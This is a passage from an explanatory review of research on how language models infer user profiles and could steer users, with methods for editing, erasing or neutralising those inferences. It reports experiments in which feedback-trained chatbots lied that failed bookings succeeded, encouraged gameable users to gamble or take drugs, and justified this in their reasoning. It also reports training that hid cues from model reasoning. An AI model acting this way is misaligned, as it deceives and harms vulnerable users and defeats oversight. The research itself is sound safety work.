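The user vector keeps nearly everything a linear probe can read and is much easier to edit. But the edits are imprecise. In Llama, changing one attribute also changed the model's answers about the other twelve an average of 37% of the time. An edit meant to make the phone customer seem less stressed could also change the model's estimate of her income.

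Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on explicit statements such as "I don't have much money". The probes scored 0.98 or more on similar statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, little better than chance. The comparison favours the authors' own method, because that method and the labels for the natural conversations both came from the model's multiple-choice answers. Still, a developer who tests a probe only on users who state their income has little idea how it will perform on users who don't, such as the phone customer.

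### Showing the profile to the user

The mildest constraint is to display the inferred profile and let the user correct it. Correction can work well when the user states who she is. Neplenbroek and colleagues shifted the models' activations towards the user's stated group, using a method based on the one in the dashboard study. For every group, the stated group was the model's top prediction in more than 77% of cases by the end of the conversation, despite the stereotyped topics. When the shift was too strong, the answer contained only the group's name.

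A display limits steering only if someone acts on it, and viewing or correcting it can be unpleasant. Five of the 19 dashboard users said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and one pointed out that a poor person might dislike having to set her own status to low. A correct profile also made some participants trust the chatbot more. If the phone customer sees that the assistant has her budget right, she may be less suspicious of the plan it earns a commission on.

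### Fixing an attribute at a neutral value

A developer could instead give the attribute the same internal value for every user. The dashboard's sum, x + Nv, does not do this because it shifts the activations for an anxious customer and a relaxed one by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a method that closes the gap along the chosen direction:

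x′ = x − (u · x − b)u

Here u is the direction for the attribute, u · x is the user's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the averages of two groups. Suppose relaxed customers average 2 on the anxiety direction and anxious customers average 6. The midpoint is 4, so the formula moves both a customer at 1 and a customer at 7 to 4 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

The researchers tested this on hiring. They gave models real résumés that signalled a candidate's race or gender, and told the models not to discriminate. This instruction worked in simple tests, but when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. In four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, fixing the models' internal representations of race and gender at the midpoint reduced the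 gap to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. It also worked when only a college affiliation hinted at race.

These results concern yes-or-no decisions about a third person, which are simpler than advice to the user. In a test closer to the phone-plan case, Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed the model towards "no information" about a user who had not stated an identity. This mostly failed, and answers that depended on the user's background mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This may be partly because they added a direction instead of setting a fixed value, but no experiment has compared the two methods on the same conversations.

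It is also unclear what neutral means for a person. When Holmov and colleagues decoded the average user vector, all three models described a European man with a middle income, no politics and no strong emotions. Moving every user to that average would make the models treat them all somewhat like him. For deafness, a midpoint makes no sense, because someone choosing a phone plan needs one that suits their own hearing.

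### Erasing an attribute

Erasure tries to remove the information altogether. The best-known method comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, who proved exactly when a linear probe becomes useless. This happens if and only if every group has the same average activations. Their formula makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

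μ is the average over all users. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes that part.

Afterwards, no linear probe can have a lower average error than one that makes the same prediction for everyone. The theorem covers the usual (convex) ways of measuring error in training and holds for the population used to calculate the averages. The averages may differ again for new kinds of users.

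A language model can compute nonlinear functions of its activations, so it may still recover information that erasure hides only from linear probes. Suppose that after erasure an activation is 0 for every relaxed customer, −1 for half the anxious customers and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, as the theorem requires, but a later layer that responds to distance from zero could identify every anxious customer.

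*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out another gap, which is that averages can be equal across all requests but differ within one kind of request. Anxious customers might score above average when they ask about shopping and below average when they ask about health. These differences could cancel out overall and meet the theorem's condition, but a linear probe used only on shopping questions would still find the anxiety. A phone-plan assistant receives only shopping questions, so its developer should equalise the averages for those questions.

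After anxiety is erased, the model may still represent the customer's divorce and income, and a later layer could combine them into a new estimate of her anxiety. Erasing anxiety may also remove some of the model's information about her budget if anxious people in the data were often short of money. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant called SPLINCE that preserves the linear relationship with whatever the task requires, which here could be the budget.

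The customer's words also remain in the model's input, so later layers can recompute the attribute from them. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply their method at every layer in turn. They tested it on grammatical information in language models and on gender bias in the older model BERT, but neither test involved advice to a user.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested a simpler form of erasure on film recommendations. They compared conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age with matched conversations that did not, and averaged the difference in activations to find a direction for each attribute. While the model wrote its recommendations, software removed that direction:

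h′ = h − α(v · h)v

With α = 1, this deletes the component along v. The researchers went up to α = 5, which leaves −4 times the original component, so the strongest edits reversed the signal instead of erasing it. At that strength, the share of Qwen3-8B's film recommendations that matched a racial stereotype fell by 12.8 percentage points in one set of conversations and 9.2 in another. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Instructions to ignore demographics worked less well, and sometimes made Mistral 7B's recommendations more stereotyped.

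Removing one attribute without disturbing another was difficult. Across 18 combinations of models and attributes, stereotyped recommendations fell significantly in seven, and the other attribute's influence stayed the same in only three of those seven. Yan and colleagues did not check whether a probe could still find the erased attribute, so the edits may have hidden its effect on film titles without removing the attribute itself.

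### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Karvonen and Marks tested models with up to 27 billion. They also found bias in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but applied their edit only to open models. The developers of commercial models have access to their own models' activations, so they could run the same tests.

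Some evidence suggests that the methods will work on other models. Holmov and colleagues converted user vectors from one model to another with a single rotation and rescaling. When two models made different inferences about a user, the receiving model's inference changed to match the other's 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. But all three models were similar in size, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

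A more serious objection is that steering depends less on age or gender than on how a person responds to pressure, which is much harder to label. A person can report her age, but she may not know that she gives in when someone reassures her. Holmov and colleagues partly address this by including emotional state and trust in AI, and edits to the trust attribute changed the models' answers at least 86% of the time. But their labels are only the model's own answers. When the researchers varied the wording and the order of the options, individual answers matched the model's majority answer only 72% to 78% of the time on average.

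A developer could get better labels by recording which users change their minds under which kinds of pressure. But the developer would have to pressure people to do this, and the resulting probe would identify the best targets for a sales pitch.

Even a probe trained on good labels might detect susceptibility without identifying the right direction to remove. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared two ways of finding directions in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and awareness of high stakes, one method was better for detection and the other for changing the model's behaviour. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. An edit could also change the model's internal picture of a situation without a corresponding change in its behaviour. A developer who holds the model's estimate of a user's anxiety at a neutral value therefore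 has to check the phone-plan recommendations as well as the probe reading.

### Damage to other abilities

Editing activations can harm answers unrelated to the attribute. Karvonen and Marks measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Setting race and gender to the midpoint lowered scores by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Setting them to zero instead left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Yan and colleagues found losses of at most 0.6 points when they deleted a direction exactly and 2.8 at their strongest setting.

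These losses are mostly small, but exams don't test whether advice suits the person who asked for it. Yan and colleagues warn that erasing age could remove protections for children along with the stereotypes. For the phone customer, a developer would want to neutralise the model's representation of her anxiety without changing those of her deafness and budget, but leakage between attributes makes that hard to guarantee. The edit would also have to depend on the request, since her anxiety is relevant if she asks how to worry less about money. Deciding when to apply the edit requires the same judgement of relevance as a retrieval gate for stored memories.

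### Who controls the edit

The same formula can raise or lower how anxious a user appears in the model's internal picture of her, and a company could use the model's estimate of her anxiety to choose its sales pitch. Three participants in the dashboard study worried that their inferred demographics would be used for targeted advertising. Holmov and colleagues also found that changing a model's internal picture of a user's intentions can weaken its refusal of harmful requests.

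Yan and colleagues responded to the risk by withholding the templates they used to plant demographic cues. Holmov and colleagues reply that an attacker would need direct access to the model's activations, and that anyone with that access could already do worse by retraining the model. This is a good answer for outside attackers, but a weaker one for the phone-plan assistant, because the company that runs the model has the access and may also earn the commission.

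## Making answers independent of irrelevant personal facts

A developer can leave the profile in the model's input and train the model to give the same answer whether or not the profile includes an irrelevant fact. The phone-plan assistant would still read that the customer is deaf and anxious about money, but only her deafness would affect its recommendation. Alternatively, software can check each answer by comparing it with the one the model gives without the profile.

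### Why ordinary training increases the differences

Developers train assistants to write answers that a reward model scores highly. Demir and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested whether those scores depend on who is asking. They used an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score answers that contained no racial or gendered words. The model scored each answer twice, under two versions of the same request that differed only in whether they described a white or a black person, or a man or a woman.

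The same answer scored higher under the white version 69% of the time and under the male version 74% of the time. The average gap was about 0.24 points in both comparisons, but it depended on which version had produced the answer. Scores under the male version were 0.38 points higher for answers written for a man but only 0.09 points higher for answers written for a woman.

The researchers split these gaps into two parts. Requests that describe a white or male person get a constant bonus of about 0.24 points. An answer also gets a bonus of about 0.15 points for gender and 0.09 for race when it is scored under the request it was written for.

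Only the second bonus affects a model trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each request, 16 in this study. Each answer's score is adjusted by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, and training then makes the above-average answers more likely. The subtraction cancels the first bonus because every answer in the group receives it, whereas the second goes only to tailored answers.

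Suppose a reward model scores a reassuring answer 8 and a plain one 6 when a phone customer sounds anxious, but 5 and 7 when she sounds relaxed. Subtracting the average of the two scores in each case leaves the reassuring answer with +1 for the anxious customer and −1 for the relaxed one. Training then makes the assistant reassure anxious customers more and relaxed customers less, without ever comparing scores between the two kinds of customer. Adding ten points to every score for relaxed customers would not change this.

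Some researchers have tried retraining the reward model to ignore irrelevant attributes. Demir and colleagues instead kept their reward model fixed and changed how training uses its scores.

### The Meta experiment

The researchers built their matched pairs from public collections of health questions, general requests and facts about well-known people. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote the two versions of each request. The versions differ in race in 1,636 pairs and in gender in 946. The researchers call a pair invariant if both versions should get the same answer, dependent if they need different answers, and agnostic if either approach is acceptable. In the main experiment, they trained only on invariant pairs.

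The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, and taught it to follow instructions using 10,000 requests from conversations that never mentioned a person. The resulting model treated the groups almost alike but was not very helpful. They then trained five copies of it for 1,000 steps. One used GRPO with only the reward model's scores, and the other four each added a different objective.

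### Four training objectives

In the formulas below, x and x′ are the two versions of a request, such as a question about phone plans asked by a woman and by a man. The model's answers are y and y′, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x.

Response matching compares the model's predictions word by word:

loss = L_GRPO + λ × average over tokens of D(q, q′)

L_GRPO is the ordinary training loss. After each token of an answer, q and q′ are the model's probabilities for the next token under the two requests. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap. The researchers set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.1.

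Suppose the next token names the plan. If the model would choose plan A 60% of the time for the woman and 50% for the man, D is about 0.005. If it would choose plan A 90% of the time for her and 10% for him, D is about 0.37. But the penalty is the average of D over all the tokens, so if the rest of a 300-token answer is the same, even this large difference in the recommendation adds only about 0.001 to the penalty. The formula also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" in place of "she".

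In the experiment, the two answers often began alike and then differed as the model inserted phrases about race or gender. One pair of requests asked about the role of a change-management executive, who was male in one request and female in the other. The model gave the male executive general duties, while the female executive also had to be a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion". The average divergence per token for this pair was only 0.007.

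Reward symmetrisation scores every answer under both requests and averages the results:

r_pair = ½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

Here τ is a set of fixed rules that swaps words such as "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", or "black" and "white", but leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged. Suppose an answer that plays on the woman's gender scores 9 under her request and 3 under the man's. Its average is 6, so it ranks below a plain answer that scores 7 under both. However, the formula does not penalise the gap between the two scores, so an answer that scores 10 and 2, averaging 6, ranks above one that scores 5 under both.

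A model trained this way still used a woman's gender to steer her towards a financial product. A man and a woman each said they wanted to buy a home and asked the model to explain fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages. It gave the man an even-handed comparison but told the woman that fixed-rate mortgages were "a safer choice" for women, citing lower average incomes and career interruptions.

Reward expectation matching compares the average scores of the two sets of answers:

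L = ½(μ − μ′)²

The average score of the answers to x is μ, and μ′ is the average for x′. To reduce the gap, training adds a correction to the reward of each answer to x:

correction = −α(μ − μ′)(r − μ)

Here r is the score of that answer and α controls the strength of the correction. The researchers set α to 0.1, and in practice they leave the answer's own score out of the average for its group. The correction for x′ works the same way in the opposite direction.

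Suppose x is the man's request, and answers to him average 8 while answers to the woman average 6. An answer to him that scores 9 loses 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 points, and one that scores 7 gains 0.2. An answer to her that scores 7 also gains 0.2. The correction therefore raises her average and lowers his, partly by rewarding worse answers to him. The ordinary reward still favours better answers to both.

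Answers with equal average scores can still differ in content, because a frightening answer and a balanced one could both score 7. The comparison also assumes that scores for different requests are on the same scale. If the reward model adds two points whenever the customer is a man, identical answers will average 6 for a woman and 8 for a man, and training will push the model to correct a difference that doesn't exist. In the experiment, the model trained this way still framed some answers around one group's identity and sometimes changed their substance.

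The transformed version removes the problem of scale by comparing both sets of answers under the same request:

L = ½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

E is an average over the model's answers. The first bracket uses the woman's request and compares the answers written for her with the man's answers after τ has rewritten them for a woman. The second bracket does the same with his request.

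If the answers are identical and the reward model adds two points for men, the first bracket is 6 − 6 and the second is 8 − 8, so the loss is zero. Suppose instead that the answers are tailored. Under her request, her answers average 7 and his rewritten answers average 5. Under his request, his answers average 9 and hers average 8. The gaps are 2 and 1, so the loss is ½ × 2² + ½ × 1² = 2.5. The gaps measure how much higher the reward model scores answers tailored to each group, which is the part of its sensitivity that GRPO would otherwise amplify.

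The errors of the model trained with this objective were mostly needless remarks. When asked about the schooling of a typical female chef, for example, the model added "or chef of any gender". The models were also asked how to help a Black grandmother choose a plan under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The model trained with GRPO alone said she needed "culturally competent" support and suggested searching for a Black Medicare navigator. The model trained with the transformed objective suggested checking her current plan and its costs.

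### What the training achieved

The reward model gave all five models similar scores on requests that mentioned no person, so by that measure the added objectives did little harm to general quality.

Three language models then scored the answers to the invariant pairs on four criteria: whether the substance would stay the same if the person's race or gender changed, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it avoided irrelevant comments. The transformed version scored highest overall, and GRPO alone scored lowest on all four.

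Each judge read one answer and imagined the other version of the request, without seeing the model's answer to it. All three judges gave the same score in 81% of ratings, but most scores were near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was only fair. The judges were also lenient, giving the weaker answer in the mortgage pair 69 out of 100.

None of the objectives restored the model's original near-equal treatment of groups. Demir and colleagues describe them as slowing the growth of bias. On DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, the model trained with GRPO alone ended with the largest gap between groups, but the model trained with reward expectation matching also ended with a much larger gap than it started with. Even with the transformed version, the reward model scored answers written for a person's own group 0.41 to 0.97 points higher,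 a gap that had been close to zero before reinforcement learning.

Strengthening the correction by raising α to 0.2 in the transformed version reduced the gap on DiscrimEval further, but it also lowered the reward, the judges' scores, and accuracy on questions where both groups should receive equal treatment.

Response matching worked well when the model chose from fixed options but much worse when it wrote freely. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, even the model trained with GRPO alone appeared less biased than the starting model. A developer who relied on BBQ would have missed the differences in written advice.

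### Keeping the differences that matter

A model trained only on invariant pairs, which need the same answer, might learn to ignore race and gender everywhere. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment that mixed invariant pairs, dependent pairs and requests without people. They applied reward symmetrisation or the transformed objective only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for everything else.

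Judges scored answers to the dependent pairs on how sensibly they used the person's race or gender. These scores fell under GRPO alone but stayed near their starting level when either objective was added. Where the attribute was relevant, models trained with either added objective used it about as much as models trained with GRPO alone. On agnostic pairs, both objectives did better than GRPO alone, whether judges scored for equal treatment or sensible tailoring.

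This suggests that a model can learn to ignore a fact for some requests and use it for others, which is encouraging for the deaf phone customer. But on multiple-choice questions that required different treatment, the transformed version gave fewer correct answers than GRPO alone. Mixing the data also removed the transformed version's advantage on DiscrimEval, where all the methods ended with the same gap.

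### From race and gender to psychological profiles

Demir and colleagues tested only race and gender, so we don't know whether the same training would work for anxiety, loneliness or deference to experts.

The first obstacle is the rewriting rule, τ. An answer written for a woman often contains words that τ can swap, but an answer written for an anxious customer, such as "this plan protects you from surprise bills", can contain no word for anxiety. Software would have to rewrite the argument to produce the answer a relaxed customer would get. The researchers note that a language model could do more complex rewriting, but that it would need much more computing and could introduce differences of its own.

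Realistic matched pairs would also be harder to write, because anxiety affects much of what people ask and how they word it. If the anxious version of a request also mentions a tighter budget, training the model to answer both versions the same way would teach it to ignore the budget.

*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for self-consistency, proposes a broader version. Developers would pair a question with two different user backgrounds and penalise predictable differences between the model's answers when the background is irrelevant to the question. In principle, a background could be a whole psychological profile.

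### Training towards the answer without the cue

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used consistency training to make models ignore a user's mistaken opinion. They paired a "clean" multiple-choice question with a "wrapped" version in which the user said they preferred a wrong answer. Consistency training needs neither a reward model nor a rewriting rule.

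In the first of two methods, the model answers the clean question, and training then makes it more likely to give that answer to the wrapped question:

loss = −log p(y | wrapped question)

Here y is the model's own answer to the clean question, so nobody has to write a model answer.

The second method trains the model to bring its activations on the wrapped question closer to those it had on the clean one, using only the closing text that the two share. To test whether this could work, the researchers first copied the clean activations directly into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. This raised the share of cases in which it avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Training achieved part of that gain, reaching 64%.

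The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy in models ranging from Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training towards the clean answers did not reduce accuracy on ordinary exam questions.

For the phone-plan assistant, the clean input would include the customer's question and the fact that she is deaf, but not that she is anxious. The model would then be trained to give the same answer when it has her full profile. If the clean input left out the whole profile, the target would be the profile-blind answer, and the model would learn to ignore her deafness too.

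Consistency training copies whatever the model does with the clean input, so if the assistant recommends the commissioned plan to everyone, training will preserve that recommendation. When Irpan and colleagues trained models to refuse disguised harmful requests, they avoided this kind of problem by using only examples in which the model had already refused the clean version.

*Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, which also appeared as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), shows that the effect of consistency training depends on the model's starting behaviour. It tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly, but it increased sycophancy. This does not contradict Irpan and colleagues,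 because the seven methods include some that make a model's answers consistent across different ways of sampling them, which can reinforce behaviour the model already has.

A model may also learn to ignore too much. In the tests on disguised harmful requests, training towards the clean answers cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused substantially more harmless requests that looked harmful. An assistant trained to ignore a customer's anxiety about bills might also begin to ignore what she says she can afford.

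### When the model stops mentioning the cue

Training a model to reproduce a whole clean answer also discourages it from mentioning the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that the model can learn not to mention a cue that still affects its answer. They used six kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion or someone else's argument for a wrong option. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B to resist the misleading arguments, then tested them on all six kinds of cue.

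After training towards clean answers, both models followed the misleading arguments less often. But when a cue did change their choice, they were much less likely to mention it in their reasoning or answer. A reader who sees "since you worry about bills" in an assistant's reasoning has some evidence that it used a user's anxiety to steer her, and training could remove that evidence while leaving some of the influence.

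The researchers' alternative, rate matching, equalises only one chosen behaviour. The model answers each version of a request many times, and each answer to the version with the cue receives this reward:

reward = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

T is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, p is how often the behaviour occurs for that version, and p_ref is how often it occurs for the reference version. Suppose the assistant recommends plan A to 60% of anxious customers and 50% of relaxed ones. For an anxious customer, an answer recommending plan A earns −(0.1)(0.4) = −0.04, and an answer recommending plan B earns −(0.1)(−0.6) = +0.06. Training therefore moves the 60% down towards 50%. The formula resembles the correction in reward expectation matching, but it compares how often the behaviour occurs instead of how highly a reward model scores the answer.

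On the five cues not seen in training, the two methods helped Llama equally, but only rate matching reduced the cues' average influence on GPT OSS. Rate matching also largely preserved the models' tendency to mention cues, although GPT OSS mentioned the misleading arguments it had trained on less often. Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for the other method, but the model had to write 128 answers to each version of every question.

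Rate matching does not require a clean input, because the reference can be the average over several versions. This would help when a customer's anxiety runs through her whole message. A developer could write anxious, relaxed and neutral versions of the message and move the assistant's rate of recommending plan A on each towards their average. But the method equalises only what the developer chooses to count. If T records just the recommended plan, the assistant could still frighten anxious customers in the rest of the answer.

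### Comparing each choice with one made without the profile

Software can also make the comparison while the assistant is in use. For each request, the model runs once with the profile and once without it, and the software intervenes if the two decisions differ. The developer does not need to retrain the model or anticipate every irrelevant fact, but the model must run twice per request. Thareja and colleagues' method for capping the influence of sensitive text makes a similar comparison token by token.

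Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested such a comparison as a privacy defence in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*. They considered an assistant that deals with outsiders, such as service providers, on a user's behalf. An outsider who cannot see the profile may still infer parts of it from the assistant's choices. For example, if the assistant picks vegetarian restaurants without being asked to, the outsider can request catering suggestions and check whether they are vegetarian too.

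The researchers built an automated attack that works this way, using up to 16 follow-up requests. It scored 0.62 out of 1 for recovering information about users, compared with 0.10 for the best earlier attack. They then tested three defences on an agent running the open model Qwen3-14B with three different memory systems.

Their own defence compares each choice with the one the agent would make without personalisation. It adds up the differences over successive requests and withholds the agent's behaviour once the total passes a threshold. The other two defences are PrivacyChecker, which assesses whether information is appropriate to share, and the theory-of-mind defence, which considers what the recipient could do with a response. The table shows how much information the attack still recovered, averaged over four benchmarks, and how well the agent did its personalised tasks on each. The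 benchmarks score tasks differently, so task scores can be compared only within a column.

| Defence | Information recovered | PersonaMem-v2 tasks | PersonaLens tasks | ETAPP tasks | LoCoMo tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Theory of mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Comparison without personalisation | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

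The comparison had the lowest average leakage but did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues report that recovery under PrivacyChecker was about 65% of its level with no defence, which implies an undefended score of about 0.49 in this test. By that estimate, the comparison prevented roughly three-fifths of the recovery. Its task scores were lower than those of the theory-of-mind defence on all four benchmarks, and no threshold the researchers tried both eliminated recovery and preserved the undefended agent's performance.

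Most of the benefit came from the comparison. In a smaller test, removing it raised recovery from 0.18 to 0.24, while no longer adding up evidence across requests raised recovery only to 0.19. Removing the comparison also made the agent do worse on every benchmark, because the defence then suppressed answers that personalisation had not changed.

### From privacy to influence

Comparing the assistant's answers with and without the profile is useful against steering because it finds the choices that the profile changed, including changes that the answer does not mention. If the assistant recommends plan A with the profile and plan B without it, something in the profile made the difference. However, software that blocked every such difference would also reduce task performance. The deaf customer, for example, would lose a data plan that her profile gave the assistant good reason to recommend.

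The rule for when to intervene works less well against steering. A privacy defence can let the first few choices through because an outsider needs several to piece together a profile. Steering can succeed with one choice, such as a two-year phone contract, so the software would have to act on the first unwarranted difference. It would also have to give the customer another answer, because she still needs to choose a plan.

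The scores also measure different things. Li and colleagues measured what an attacker learned but did not test whether the agent's choices changed what users believed or bought. A vegetarian restaurant recommendation reveals the user's diet but is still useful to her, while a frightening description of plan B may reveal little to an outsider and still change her decision.

The comparison would not catch all steering. Software that compares only the recommended plan will miss changes in tone and emphasis. It will also miss a sales pitch that is generic or that exploits anxiety the customer shows in the current message, because such a pitch can appear in both runs.

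Comparing freely generated answers would also produce false alarms, because the answers vary randomly. Li and colleagues reduced this variation by having the model always choose its most likely next token. With an ordinary assistant, the software would need several runs of each kind to distinguish the profile's influence from chance.

A better comparison for advice would keep the relevant facts in both runs. The software could generate one recommendation using the customer's whole profile and another using only her deafness and budget. If the two differed, it could give her the second. Li and colleagues did not test this version, and someone would still have to decide which facts are relevant to the request.

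## Removing the incentive to change the user

A developer can change the training reward so that altering a user's fears, beliefs or wishes does not increase it. Hiding part of a profile, or training the model to ignore it, leaves the incentive to change the user in place. If training rewards the phone-plan assistant for selling plan A, a model that loses one cue about a customer can learn to use another.

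### How rewarding approval rewards changing people

Clicks, ratings and return visits depend on the user's state of mind as well as on the quality of the answer. Training an assistant on these measures reinforces whatever scores highly, even if the developer only wants to serve users better. If customers give higher ratings when the assistant first alarms them about surprise bills and then reassures them, training will favour that pattern.

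*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in software that chooses videos, articles or products for people. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes click more than people with mild ones. A system trained to maximise engagement over months can gain by moving users towards those preferences. The usual measures of engagement do not measure this change, so a system that completely replaced a user's tastes would score well as long as she kept clicking.

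### Training on simulated feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models learn to exploit users in this way. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as drinking or gambling. In others, they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, discussed politics, or asked the chatbot to book a trip. The booking tool always failed, but the users couldn't see this.

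In each round of training, the chatbot responded to 160 opening situations, and a model standing in for the user rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to make answers like those in the top group more likely and answers like those in the bottom group less likely, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

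The chatbot behaved well at first in almost every setting, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging users to gamble or take drugs, and telling them that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes, instead of lying about a booking, it talked users out of the trip, which also avoided the bad rating it would get for admitting an error. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

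In these runs, every user gave high ratings to harmful answers. The researchers call such users gameable. In the therapy setting, they then mixed gameable users with others who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still treating the rest properly. It recognised them from a background description, similar to a stored memory, that included traits such as trusting the chatbot too readily.

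The chatbot could also target gameable users through a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up in which half the users were gameable, the researchers varied only the favourite colour in the user descriptions, using red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to exploit the red group faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible. It could also target gameable users without any description when users' messages gave reasonably clear signs. When the opening messages were identical, it used what users said next, and gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

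These variations show why a retrieval gate is a weak defence if the reward stays the same. The gate could hide from the system that the phone customer defers to experts, but training would still reward the system for using any other detail correlated with deference, including her reactions during the conversation.

### Attempts to repair the training

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even at up to 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. A model trained with 2% of users gameable scored the same as the original model because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered its harmful answers.

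The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking at all, which the filter was worse at detecting.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have reliably exposed the harmful advice either. When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

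### How far the finding extends

These experiments used only simulated users, who may approve too easily. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compared human and simulated conversations, found that human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. The simulated users became highly sycophantic as soon as they had an answer to respond to. Training on their feedback could therefore teach a model to exploit approval faster than training on real people's feedback would.

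Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of real users to rate answers the way the gameable users did. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. A handful of cases cannot show that this training caused the chatbots' behavior, and other features of those products may have contributed.

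*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested the idea again on 11 open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers adapted the therapy, advice and political settings so that half the users in each were gameable, and trained the models with GRPO. A separate model scored how harmful each answer was. Its scores matched the three researchers' ratings about as closely as those ratings matched one another.

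Larger models singled out gameable users less in the therapy setting but more in the advice and political settings. The rank correlation between model size and the gap in harmful treatment was −0.84 in the therapy setting (−1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap), 0.81 in the advice setting and 0.72 in the political setting.

To find out why, the researchers altered the advice setting step by step. The therapy prompt had told the model that it was a therapist and described vulnerable users' traits, whereas the advice prompt left the model to infer from a user's wording that she wanted validation. Once the model was given the therapist's role, exploitation no longer rose with model size. The therapy pattern returned only after the researchers also stated the users' traits and removed the differences in wording. Larger models therefore seem to take more care when the prompt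 states that a user is vulnerable, and to exploit her more when they have only inferred it.

This complicates the case for removing sensitive facts from a profile. If software deletes a note that the phone customer is easily persuaded, it may remove a warning while leaving the cue in her anxious wording. Eshuijs and colleagues also used simulated users, with equal numbers of each kind, so they did not test whether their models would find a 2% minority.

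### Tracing the path from action to reward

To fix the reward, a developer first has to know which variables the system benefits from changing. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) developed a way to read this from a causal influence diagram. The diagram has nodes for the system's decisions, the rewards it is trained to maximise and other relevant variables. An arrow into a decision node means that the system knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. Any other arrow means that the first node affects the second.

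In one example, a system recommends how many calories a user should eat, and its reward is her fitness. The right amount depends on how active she is, which the system estimates from a step counter. Her activity affects her fitness, but in the causal diagram the recommendation does not affect her activity. The system therefore has an incentive to learn how active she is, but it cannot raise its reward by changing her activity.

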